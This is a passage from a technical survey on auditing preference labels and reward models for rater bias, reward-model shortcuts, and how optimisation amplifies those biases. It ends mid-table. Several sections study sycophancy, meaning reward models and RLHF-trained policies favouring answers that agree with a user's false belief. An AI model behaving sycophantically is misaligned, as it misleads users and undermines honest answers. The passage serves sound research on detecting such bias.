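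Low agreement therefore needs an explanation before anyone acts on it. Sometimes the score is low because raters seldom use one of the labels, which makes chance agreement high. In *BAIT* (2026), two people marked which of 50 news articles contained a bandwagon appeal, and they gave the same answer on 45. But one marked only three articles and the other four, so they would have agreed on 87% by chance. Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure, was therefore just 0.23. Sometimes one rater applies a different standard. *COBIAS* (2024) reports a kappa of −0.08 and traces much of the disagreement to one person who answered "yes" 95.8% of the time. Later raters reached 0.71, which the researchers attribute to their shared background in computer science, so even the improvement may reflect a shared habit of judging.

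Low agreement also does not rule out a shared bias. If every rater independently picks the more trustworthy-looking portrait 60% of the time, and the two portraits are otherwise equal, two raters agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of pairs. With sides assigned at random, alpha is about 0.04, so someone looking only at alpha would mistake the bias for noise.

### Swapped positions and repeated pairs

The simplest check on individual raters is to show them some pairs twice, with left and right swapped and enough time in between for them to forget. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of chatbots in several languages, did this with 10% of its comparisons, and raters gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average.

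Suppose raters see 200 pairs twice, with the sides swapped the second time. They choose the same output both times in 150 pairs, the left side both times in 35, and the right side both times in 15. If raters favoured neither side, the 50 inconsistent pairs would split about 25 to 25, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The actual count of 35 for the left is 2.8 standard deviations above 25, so raters likely favour the left. Across all 400 judgements, they chose the left side 55% of the time.

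Without swapped pairs, a preference for one side is hard to interpret. Raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) favoured the second response by 5.1%. The researchers suggest that people may favour the answer they read last, and that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. If the developer assigned sides at random, a side preference cannot favour any type of output on average, but it still adds noise. The auditor can estimate a separate side preference for each rater, as *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) does. That paper separates people who always choose one side from people who do so only when they are tired or can't decide. The second group's ratings of clear-cut pairs are mostly unaffected.

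Repeated comparisons also show how stable raters' choices are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). Ignoring ties, this is the rate expected if people chose their usual favourite 80% of the time on each occasion (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Agreement was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons that difference could easily be chance. The researchers used only the stronger preferences to train and test their reward model.

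Some raters score the same item so inconsistently that their scores for it may not reflect any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater in the PRISM dataset who scored the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. When one person in PRISM scored two near-identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs.

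Dropping inconsistent raters also changes which opinions a dataset represents. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link between consistency and higher scores could be partly a ceiling effect, since people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to contradict themselves, but the filter changes the verdicts either way.

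Swaps and repeats detect raters who favor one side or answer carelessly, but a rater who always picks the more attractive face will pass every one of these tests. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about instructions, noting that a rater who reads "helpful" as "informative" can be perfectly consistent while answering a different question from one who reads it as "emotionally supportive". To find out whether raters rely on an impression such as attractiveness, the auditor has to include it as a variable in the analysis.

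### How much each rater relies on an impression

The regression on existing labels, described earlier, included a spread in raters' trust effects. This term is called a random slope, and it also gives an estimate for each person:

log-odds that rater i chooses A = (a + u_i) + (b + s_i) × (trust difference) + other terms

The random intercept u_i is the rater's tendency to choose one side. The random slope s_i is how much more or less than average the rater responds to apparent trustworthiness. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) fits random intercepts and slopes for both people and questions, because some people may prefer one model more strongly than others do, and some questions may suit that model better.

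The model pulls each rater's estimate towards the group average, and does so more strongly when the rater has made fewer choices. In the earlier invented example, the average trust coefficient was 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.25 between raters. Suppose one rater's 50 choices, taken alone, suggest a coefficient of 0.80. If trust differences have a standard deviation of one point, that figure has a standard error of about 0.28, and the model's estimate is 0.46. If 200 choices had suggested the same coefficient, the estimate would be 0.66. This adjustment protects raters from accusations based on a chance run of choices, but the auditor can learn little about someone who made only ten.

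Leaving out random slopes can make a few raters' tastes look like a general finding. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, the differences between the eight systems' average scores were significant relative to the leftover noise in single ratings (F = 18.6). But the three raters favoured different systems, and relative to that variation, the differences between systems were no larger than expected by chance (F = 0.59, p = 0.76), so other raters might well have chosen another winner.

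Random slopes are not always worth the extra complexity. *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects* (2020) found that they added nothing to random intercepts when people judged whether one sentence followed from another. An auditor can fit the model with and without random slopes and compare the results.

The most important case is when the slopes barely differ across raters. If every rater has a trust coefficient close to 0.20, the whole workforce shares the bias, and there are no outliers to retrain or remove.

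### Rater groups, vendors and instructions

The same regression can compare raters at different vendors if each vendor has its own trust coefficient. Suppose the coefficient is 0.10 at one vendor and 0.40 at another. If two equally good answers differ by one point in trust, raters would choose the more trustworthy-seeming one 52% of the time at the first vendor and 60% at the second. The comparison is fair only if both vendors judged similar pairs. If one handled medical questions and the other creative writing, the auditor should send a random sample of the same pairs to both.

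Auditors can also look for differences that nobody thought to test. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks text representations into many separate features, to find which features a dataset's raters reward. Running the method on each vendor's labels could suggest new differences to test on fresh data.

Instructions may affect ratings as much as the choice of raters does. When the researchers revised their instructions during the pilots for *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), the rate of unanimous agreement on whether an answer was correct rose from 0.61 to 0.75. The ten-pair example shows that higher agreement could mean that raters understood the task better or that they adopted the same shortcut. To tell which, the auditor can randomly assign raters to the old or new wording, then compare the two groups' accuracy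 on verified items and their trust coefficients.

### Drift within sessions and jumps between batches

Raters' accuracy can also change as they work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) tracks individual raters in CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which people sorted images into ten categories with an average accuracy of 94.9%. One rater was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then became much less accurate. Another passed eight of ten attention checks but declined in the second half of the session, so passing most checks does not guarantee steady accuracy.

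Long runs of the same answer may indicate fatigue. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in later batches. For two of the three raters, runs of five or more became common in the batches where agreement fell most. In preference labeling, if responses are randomly assigned to the left or right side, the rater's left and right choices should behave like coin tosses, with an average run of two.

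Tired raters may rely more on impressions even if their run lengths don't change. The auditor can test this by letting the trust coefficient vary with time into the session. If the coefficient rises from 0.10 to 0.30, raters go from choosing the more trustworthy-seeming of two equally good answers 52% of the time to 57%. Prompts should appear in random order, because a cluster of difficult questions late in the session could produce the same change.

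A sudden jump in a rater's labels usually has an external cause, such as a new rubric. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), one of two people labelling annoying phrases in research papers marked 5.6% of comparable items as annoying in one batch and 10.0% in the next. The rate was flat within each batch, and the second batch was labelled on a different day, after the researchers had analysed the first. On 80 hidden repeats, this person changed two labels to "annoying" and none from it, which is too small a change for steady drift to explain the jump.

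The auditor can measure the effect of a rubric change by having raters judge the same set of pairs under the old and new rubrics. Comparing ordinary labels from before and after the change is weaker, because developers often introduce a new rubric at the same time as a new model or vendor.

### Verified answers and expert labels

The checks so far don't show whether raters chose correctly. To test that, the auditor needs some pairs with verified answers, or at least labels from people with more expertise. For *Play Favorites* (2025), a more experienced team relabelled 210 items. The ordinary raters agreed with that team 91% of the time on average, and more than 84% of the time on every quality they judged.

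High accuracy like this can still hide a strong bias, so the auditor should count errors separately according to which answer makes the better impression. Suppose raters judge 400 pairs with one verifiably correct answer each. The correct answer sounds more confident in half the pairs, and the wrong one does in the other half.

| Which answer sounds more confident | Pairs | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
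| The correct one | 200 | 6 | 97% |
| The wrong one | 200 | 30 | 85% |
| All pairs | 400 | 36 | 91% |

In log-odds, 97% is 3.48 and 85% is 1.73. Under the extended Bradley–Terry model, confidence adds to correctness in the first row and subtracts from it in the second, so the effect of confidence is half the difference, or 0.87. If both answers were equally correct, these raters would choose the more confident one about 70% of the time. Most real preference data consists of answers closer in quality than these verified pairs, so the bias would affect far more than 9% of labels.

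Expert labels are a weaker standard than verified facts. If the experts share the ordinary raters' preference for confident answers, the split by impression will show no difference.

### When raters judge whether something is real

To study perceived authenticity, researchers often ask people whether an output is real or fake. People's accuracy depends on how well they can tell the difference and how readily they answer "real". Signal detection theory separates these two factors using the hit rate, which is how often a rater calls real outputs real, and the false-alarm rate, which is how often the rater calls fake ones real. The function z converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve, where 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 80% becomes 0.84.

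Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the two positions. The criterion, c, measures the lean towards one answer. For a rater with 80% hits and 60% false alarms:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms) = 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59

c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)] = −½ × (0.84 + 0.25) = −0.55

A d′ of zero means the rater cannot tell real outputs from fake ones. A negative c means the rater leans towards answering "real", and a positive c means the rater leans towards "fake". The table compares three raters who each see equal numbers of real and fake outputs.

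| Rater | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards "real" | 80% | 60% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| No lean | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Leans towards "fake" | 40% | 20% | 60% | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these raters, although one accepts three times as many fakes as another. Accuracy also changes with the mix of outputs. The rater who leans towards answering "real" would score 72% if four-fifths of the outputs were real and 48% if only one-fifth were, with no change in the rater's ability or habits.

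Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, analysed the judgements of 172 people this way. Participants saw 20 photographs of real faces and 20 faces generated by a diffusion model, each for 2.75 seconds. They called about 74% of the real faces and 43% of the synthetic ones real. Their accuracy was 65% for faces, with a d′ of 0.85 and a c of −0.24, and 54% for voices, with a d′ of 0.20 and a c of −0.07. People therefore leaned towards answering "real", even though the researchers had told them to expect fakes. Ivory and colleagues suggest that this bias could be stronger in everyday life, where people have less reason to be suspicious.

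The earlier results on White faces (52.2% hits and 69.5% false alarms) give a d′ of −0.46 and a c of −0.28, so participants leaned towards answering "human" and gave that answer more often for artificial faces than for real ones. A study that shows only real faces, like the one by Makowski and colleagues, has no false alarms, so it can't give a d′ or c.

A rater's general tendency to answer "real" cancels out when they compare two outputs, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell real from fake, still affects the result. Under the usual assumption of two bell curves of equal width, a rater with a d′ of 0.59 would pick the real output from a real–fake pair about 66% of the time. If that rater also preferred outputs that seemed real, their preference labels would favour real ones even when the instruction was about something else.

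### The rater-state hypothesis

Raters' judgements can also shift together if they all work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under sustained strain come to reward different answers, particularly in emotional conversations. People often use their own feelings as a clue when they judge something, so a distressed rater might favour a reply that immediately acknowledges the user's pain, validates it without conditions and puts off practical advice. They call this style "survival level emotional authenticity", a term that describes how a reply reads and does not imply that anyone or anything feels the emotion.

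The strain on raters could come from preference prompts that describe abuse or suicide, or from labelling harmful content, if a vendor moves people between the two tasks. Strain from the prompts should shift a rater's choices within a session as distressing prompts accumulate, while strain from labelling should shift them after the rater returns to preference ranking.

The paper makes five predictions.

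| Prediction | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Raters' preference for unconditional validation rises with their total exposure to distressing content | Rater-level records, which developers keep private |
| The validating style is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral ones | Model outputs |
| Models trained with different raters under different conditions differ most on distressing prompts | Outputs, and knowledge of the raters' conditions |
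| Affected models give more validation for each suggestion or referral | Outputs, and knowledge of the raters' conditions |
| On borderline safety prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models offer support more often than a formulaic refusal | Outputs, and knowledge of the raters' conditions |

The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety. The auditor samples at least five answers per prompt from each model, with and without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and measures their style. One measure is the number of validating sentences plus one, divided by the number of redirecting sentences plus one. An answer with four validating sentences and one redirecting sentence scores 2.5, while the reverse scores 0.4. The auditor then compares the models on each type of prompt.

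The paper presents no direct evidence that any preference rater has shifted in this way. The documented cases of strain come mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and nobody has shown that the strain affected preference labels. The output audit could not show it either, because a warmer style might be the company's choice. The planned pilot tests only whether the measurements work. It compares three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model for which GPT-4o, not people, rated the newly generated preference pairs.

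A developer could test the hypothesis much more directly with its own records. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest estimating a rater's exposure from the share of recent prompts that were sensitive, then checking whether the rater's preferences drift as exposure changes, after accounting for topic, model version and rubric changes. If preferences stay stable, the hypothesis becomes less plausible. The developer could strengthen the test by showing raters the same neutral pairs after randomly chosen distressing or ordinary prompts, so that the content of the pairs could not explain a change in preferences. Any experiment that deliberately exposes people to distressing material would need ethical review.

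### Tracing a reward model's errors back to labels

Influence functions work in the opposite direction, from a reward model's mistakes to the labels that contributed to them. The auditor needs a small validation set of labels known to be sound. For each training label, the method estimates how the reward model's error on that set would change if the label counted slightly more in training:

influence = −(validation gradient) · H⁻¹ · (training gradient)

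A gradient is how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters. The training gradient gives the direction in which one label pushes the parameters, and the validation gradient gives the direction that would increase the error on the trusted labels. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the training loss curves, and so how far a push would move each parameter. If the influence is positive, the label makes the model worse on the validation set. Suppose a rater preferred a rambling answer to a short, correct one. That label raises the reward for length, which increases the error on a validation set that favors concise answers, so its influence is positive.

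Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, using 15,000 labels from a public dataset of chatbot comparisons. They reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers and, in a separate experiment, 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones, which flatter or agree with the user. They then trained reward models and ranked the labels by influence. The validation set for length contained 2,629 pairs won by a concise, helpful answer, and the one for sycophancy contained 171 pairs won by a helpful answer without flattery.

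The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen reversed label ranks above a randomly chosen unaltered one, so guessing gives 0.5. Influence functions reached an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for other methods that rank labels by a score. GPT-4o, when asked to judge the pairs, caught fewer reversed labels than influence functions did at the same rate of false alarms.

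An AUC of 0.80 is not high enough to delete labels automatically. If the influence scores of reversed and unaltered labels followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that caught half of the 984 reversed labels would also flag about 1,640 others. Fewer than a quarter of the flagged labels would be reversed, though some of the others might contain human errors. The scores are more useful for deciding which labels people should check first.

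Min and colleagues tried that on the original labels, with none reversed. People reviewed the 100 labels with the most harmful influence, as measured on the concise validation set, and judged 47 to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 randomly chosen labels. The method finds doubtful labels, but this does not prove that length caused the errors. Reviewing 100 random pairs in which the longer answer had won would show how much the method improves on simply selecting such pairs.

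The result also depends heavily on the validation set. As few as 50 examples were enough to detect the reversed labels, but the AUC fell to 0.62 when the researchers took the examples from a different dataset. If the people who made the trusted labels share the raters' bias, the method will make labels from raters who resisted that bias appear harmful.

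## Testing whether the reward model has learned the bias

A reward model does not always copy the bias in its labels. Training can weaken the bias, and a developer who tries to correct it can overcorrect and reverse it. Any bias that remains can grow when the policy is trained on the reward model's scores. The auditor therefore has to test the reward model directly, and should first work out the smallest bias that would matter.

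### How a small shift in labels grows

In the earlier example by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, a bias that turned a 50–50 split into 53–47 added about 0.12 to the fitted score difference. How much this changes the policy depends on how strongly the developer optimises it against the reward model.

Developers usually train the policy to maximise:

average score − λ × KL(policy ‖ base model)

The base model is the policy before this training, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the base model's. A larger λ keeps the two closer together. For a single prompt, the ideal policy gives output y the probability:

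π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / λ) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the base model's probability, r(y) is the score, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the formula for output A by the one for output B removes Z:

π(A) / π(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] × exp((r_A − r_B) / λ)

A score difference of 0.12 therefore multiplies the relative odds of A by exp(0.12 / λ). The table shows the result if A and B are the only possible outputs.

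| λ | Odds of A multiplied by | A's share if it starts at 50% | A's share if it starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 56% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% | 55% |

At λ = 1, a policy that starts at 50–50 ends up matching the raters' 53–47 split. Any smaller λ exaggerates it.

Optimisation magnifies real quality differences in the same way, so the bias changes which output the policy favours only when the two are close in quality. If B is truly better by 0.05, the biased scores still put A ahead by 0.07, and at λ = 0.1 the policy produces A twice as often as B. If B is better by 0.5, the policy still produces B far more often, but the bias cuts the ratio from about 148 to 1 to about 45 to 1.

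These figures assume that the reward model reproduces the 53–47 split exactly and that training reaches the ideal policy. Either assumption may fail in practice. The scale of the scores also matters, since halving every score without changing λ halves the exponent. The base model must also already produce A sometimes, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

### When optimisation makes a feature more common

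Real outputs differ in many ways at once, so a bias towards a feature does not guarantee that the feature will spread. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general condition. Their example is sycophancy, in which an answer agrees with a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any feature. Let g be 1 if an output has the feature and 0 if it does not. Under the ideal policy, the feature's frequency changes by:

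Cov(g, exp(r / λ)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the base model's outputs. The feature becomes more common if exp(r / λ) is higher on average for outputs with the feature than for outputs without it. With weak optimisation (a large λ), this depends on which group has the higher average score. With strong optimisation, a few very high scores in one group can outweigh a lower average score.

Suppose half of a generator's portraits are attractive. Of these, 95% score 0 and 5% score 1, while every other portrait scores 0.1. The attractive portraits have the lower average score, 0.05, and at λ = 1 their share falls from 50% to 49.6%. At λ = 0.1 their share rises to 99.8%, almost entirely because of the few that score 1. An auditor who compared only average scores would wrongly predict that their share falls at λ = 0.1 too.

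Choosing the best of N outputs has a similar effect, except that only the ranking of the scores matters. If half of the portraits are attractive and these always score higher than the rest, even slightly, the best of four will be attractive 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴).

Shapira and colleagues also connect this condition to the preference labels. They pair each output that has the feature with each output that lacks it, convert the raters' preference in each pair to log-odds, and average the results. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, the sign of this average shows which group gets the higher average score.

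An average win rate can give a different result from an average score. Suppose raters compare a sycophantic answer with ten corrections. They prefer the sycophantic answer 60% of the time against nine of the corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is exceptionally clear. The sycophantic answer wins 54% of comparisons overall. But its average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) = −0.09, so the corrections have the higher average score.

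If the reward model fits the labels imperfectly, the result still holds when the bias is large enough relative to the model's error. For a bias of 0.12 and preferences between 10% and 90%, the formula requires the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities to be less than about 1.1 percentage points. This requirement is strict, so an auditor who finds a small bias in the labels still needs to measure whether it reached the reward model's scores.

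### The order of the tests

The audit starts with controlled comparisons and ends with the reward model in use.

| Test | What the auditor does | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs | Scores two versions of an output that differ in one feature | Differences between unrelated outputs |
| Edit strength | Changes the feature by several amounts and correlates the amount with the score | An accident of one particular edit |
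| Control models | Scores the same outputs with models that were not trained on preferences | A response that similar models would show without preference training |
| Unedited data | Relates the feature to the score in ordinary outputs | Flaws introduced by editing |
| Optimisation | Generates outputs that score highly and measures the feature | A bias that has no visible effect in use |

A reward model normally gives the same output the same score every time, so the auditor does not need repeated judgements. The uncertainty comes from the choice of outputs, and testing a thousand edits of ten faces does not increase the number of faces sampled.

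### Scoring minimal pairs

If developers trained the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss and did not rescale its scores, the auditor can convert a score difference into a predicted preference. Raw score differences from models with different scales are not comparable.

In one example from Mannering and colleagues, Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator from 2022, was used to make an attractive face, and the result had misshapen irises and overly smooth skin. They then gave a blurred copy to GPT-Image-2, a 2026 generator, and asked for an unattractive face. The new image had no obvious flaws, but all four preference models they tried scored it lower. The gap was 0.04 points on HPSv2.1 (0.30 against 0.26) and 1.68 on MPS (9.23 against 7.55). MPS scores may vary more in general, so the larger gap doesn't show that MPS is more biased. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of that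 model's scores on ordinary images would make the comparison fairer. A single pair also can't show how often this happens.

For text, researchers can choose questions with verifiable answers, which makes it easier to separate a feature from quality. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Bias After Another* with five language reward models, four recent ones and an older one built on DeBERTa. To test for length bias, they compared an incorrect answer to school mathematics questions, averaging 184 words, with two correct answers, a shorter one averaging 171 words and a padded one averaging 477. A reward model that judged only correctness would choose each correct answer over the incorrect one equally often.

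The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually chose a padded correct answer over an incorrect one. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a short incorrect answer over a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected. An auditor who assumed these models shared raters' preference for long answers would have got the direction of the bias wrong.

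The same study tested the effect of expressing uncertainty by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to an answer. When the correct answer contained such a phrase, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Changing the order of the answer options shifted the models' choices by 2% to 28%, depending on the model and position.

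To test for sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions that the reward model answered correctly by itself. They then added a correct or incorrect suggestion from a user and recorded how often the reward model agreed with it. Ideally, it would agree with every correct suggestion and no incorrect ones.

| Reward model | Agreed when the user was wrong | Agreed when the user was right |
|---|---|---|
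| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The AllenAI model looks best when tested only on cases where the user is right, but it accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions, so an auditor needs to test both correct and incorrect suggestions. The three Skywork models shared a training pipeline but started from different language models. Their results still ranged from 24% to 43%, so differences in the preference data are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

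Fein and colleagues also tried removing each bias by deleting the corresponding direction from the reward model's internal representation. This reduced the length, uncertainty and position biases. It could not reduce sycophancy, meaning agreement with users who are wrong, without side effects such as less agreement with users who were right. The sycophancy bias therefore seems to overlap with information the model uses to recognise good answers.

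### Finding features nobody thought to test

Minimal pairs test only the features an auditor has chosen. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to suggest more features. The model reads two answers and describes what might have given one the higher score, such as a more organised layout. A second language model then adds that feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls.

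The researchers used the results of these tests to train the explainer further. For one reward model, FsfairX, 48% of the best explainer's suggestions passed in both directions, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. More than half of the best explainer's suggestions still failed, so a plausible explanation from a language model is only a hypothesis.

Passing both tests does not show that a feature is a bias, either. In one example, a user asks why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring answer is muddled about whether they have wings. The suggested feature is answering the question directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raises the score from 0.30 to 3.03, but it also makes the answer more accurate, so the higher score may be deserved.

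The test counts any change in the expected direction, however small, and has no placebo edit to show how much editing itself affects the score. Two language models gave the edits average ratings above 9 out of 10 for changing only the intended feature, but one of them had also made the edits, so an auditor should have people check a sample of them.

To look for biases in RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues generated explanations for 50 pairs of answers. They kept those that passed both tests and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human preference. GPT-5.5 then grouped them into six possible biases:

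- padding an answer without adding information
- using polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating details from the user's question
- covering related topics the user did not ask about
- making claims more assertively
- adding precise statements of uncertainty, such as "80–90% confidence"

The last item may seem to conflict with the penalty for uncertainty found by Fein and colleagues, but the two studies tested different reward models. A precise percentage may also make an answer seem expert, while a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" makes it seem weak, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

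A method that keeps only examples where the reward model disagrees with human labels can miss biases that the model shares with the raters. If raters prefer polished language and the reward model has learned to do the same, they will agree, and the method will discard the example. The method is therefore better at finding errors that arose during training than biases inherited from raters. To detect inherited biases, the auditor needs verified answers or pairs of responses matched on quality.

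### Edit strength and control models

Mannering and colleagues carried out the most complete audit of this kind for images. They started with 100 faces and used a Diffusion Autoencoder to edit 40 attributes, such as age, hair colour and attractiveness, one at a time. They edited each attribute at four random strengths per face, which produced 16,000 images. Seven models scored the images, with the caption "a photo of a face" for those that required one. The team then correlated each attribute's edit strength with the scores.

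| Model | Trained on preferences | Strongest correlate | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | Attractiveness (0.68) | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Yes | Attractiveness (0.64) | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Yes | Attractiveness (0.52) | 0.52 |
| MPS | Yes | Attractiveness (0.49) | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Yes | Narrow eyes (−0.39) | 0.30 |
| LAION-Aesthetics | No | Blond hair (0.37) | Not in the top five |
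| CLIP | No | Heavy makeup (−0.33) | Not in the top five |

Attractiveness ranked first in four of the five preference models, but the lead was sometimes small. For MPS, a pointy nose also had a correlation of 0.49, and for HPSv3 an oval face reached 0.47. A correlation of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.04 if the 400 images for each attribute were independent, but they came from only 100 faces, so the true error could be as high as 0.08. There is therefore stronger evidence that attractiveness affects these models' scores than that it affects them more than any other attribute does.

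A correlation also does not show how many points an edit adds. An auditor should subtract each original face's average score, so that differences between faces do not add noise, and then report the average score change for each edit.

The researchers repeated the test with an empty caption, captions that named the edited attribute, and captions written by a language model. The language model's captions usually weakened the correlation with attractiveness, and eliminated it for ImageReward. ImageReward's rating instructions emphasized personal taste the least, which fits the user study's result on wording, but the reward models also differ in other ways.

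CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a caption, is a particularly useful control because several of the preference models started from it. If the editing model had simply made attractive faces look sharper, CLIP and LAION-Aesthetics might have favoured them too. Attractiveness was not among the strongest correlates of their scores, which suggests that preference training introduced the pattern.

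A reward model can learn to favor attractive faces even if its raters judged only fidelity, so this preference does not prove that the raters were biased. If better image generators also make more attractive faces, those raters would choose the attractive face more often, and the model could learn to reward attractiveness from accurate labels. A developer could test this by collecting two sets of labels for the same images, one under a fidelity instruction and one under an aesthetic instruction, and training otherwise identical reward models on each set. If the two models responded differently to attractiveness, the difference in labels would be the likely cause.

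### Repeating the test on unedited data

An editing tool may change more than the named attribute, so Mannering and colleagues also scored real photographs. They focused on HPSv3 because its training data included photographs, while the other preference models were trained only on generated images. HPSv3's scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in both collections they tested, CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500, so attractiveness accounted for about 12% of the variation in the scores.

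In the LASSO analysis of the CelebA-HQ photographs, attractiveness stayed in the model until the penalty reached 0.63. The next attributes, wearing a hat and having an oval face, dropped out at 0.25. That lead is much clearer than in some of the edited-face results.

Editing flaws cannot explain the results from the photographs, but more attractive people may have had better photographs, as in the user study. Editing the same face avoids that problem. Neither test separates attractiveness from features that tend to accompany it, such as youth, which had a correlation of 0.56 with PickScore's scores in the edited faces.

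Language reward models can also respond to which model wrote an answer. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers written by 24 language models and measured how typical each answer was of ten language models, by comparing the probability each of the ten gave to the text with the median probability from the others. The reward models' scores were weakly related to this measure. The average absolute correlations were 0.08 to 0.12, though some combinations had correlations between 0.2 and 0.4 in size. A reward model with this bias could favour a policy whose writing resembles a familiar chatbot's, even if its answers are no better.

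### Shortcuts from the training dataset

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, investigated where such shortcuts come from. They used PRISM, which contains about 57,900 preference pairs and answers from 21 chatbots, and COMMUNITY, which contains about 137,000 pairs. For each dataset they trained 25 reward models on different subsets of users, so that each pair was in the training data for 20 models and absent for five. They then calculated:

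memorisation = average probability of the correct choice when the pair was in training − average probability when it was not

If models trained on a pair give the correct choice a 90% probability and models not trained on it give 60%, the memorisation score is 0.30. The researchers used 84 features of each answer, and information about the users and chatbots, to predict which pairs had high scores.

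Reward models memorised many pairs in which the user strongly preferred one answer. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a poor use of memorisation, since a good reward model should judge obvious cases by a general rule and memorise only difficult ones.

The other main predictors came from how the datasets were built. In PRISM, the most important was which chatbots had written the answers. The reward models learned to favour the style of chatbots that users usually preferred, then memorised the exceptions. In COMMUNITY, the models were much less accurate on unseen pairs for users with at most a secondary education. These users did not differ from others in English proficiency or topics, but almost all had joined in a second round of recruitment. The researchers conclude that the models had memorised something specific to that group.

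The reward models also favoured longer answers and answers that complied with the request. When the preferred answer in a training pair was short or a refusal, the models tended to memorise that pair without changing their general preference. An auditor who tests for length bias on training pairs may therefore underestimate it.

A shortcut can still produce correct predictions on a random test set from the same dataset, because that set contains the same chatbots and groups of users. The auditor should also test on chatbots, vendors or recruitment groups that were absent from training. If accuracy drops sharply, the reward model may have learned shortcuts that do not apply elsewhere.

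These results are associations, and the scores are noisy because each pair was absent from only five models. The main experiments used a small language model with about one billion parameters, but a more limited test with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

### Optimising against the score

The last test is whether the bias affects what a policy produces. Shapira and colleagues first measured the bias in public reward models, then checked whether it predicted the effect of optimisation. For each question containing a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions.

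They then had a language model generate several new answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on questions where the reward model favoured agreement and less common on the others. The average score gap therefore predicted the direction of change in this experiment, although in theory a few extreme scores could have reversed it. Because an overall average could hide both effects, an auditor should report results by type of question.

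Mannering and colleagues finetuned two image generators for three rounds, one using HPSv2.1 and the other using PickScore. They generated 5,000 images after each round and used software to predict how attractive the faces were, from 0 to 1. Predicted attractiveness trended upwards for both generators.

They also used ReNO, which leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the random noise from which it starts an image. They generated 5,000 images per generator with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", adjusting the noise 20 times for each image to raise its HPSv2.1 score.

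| Generator | Predicted attractiveness before | After | HPSv2.1 score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
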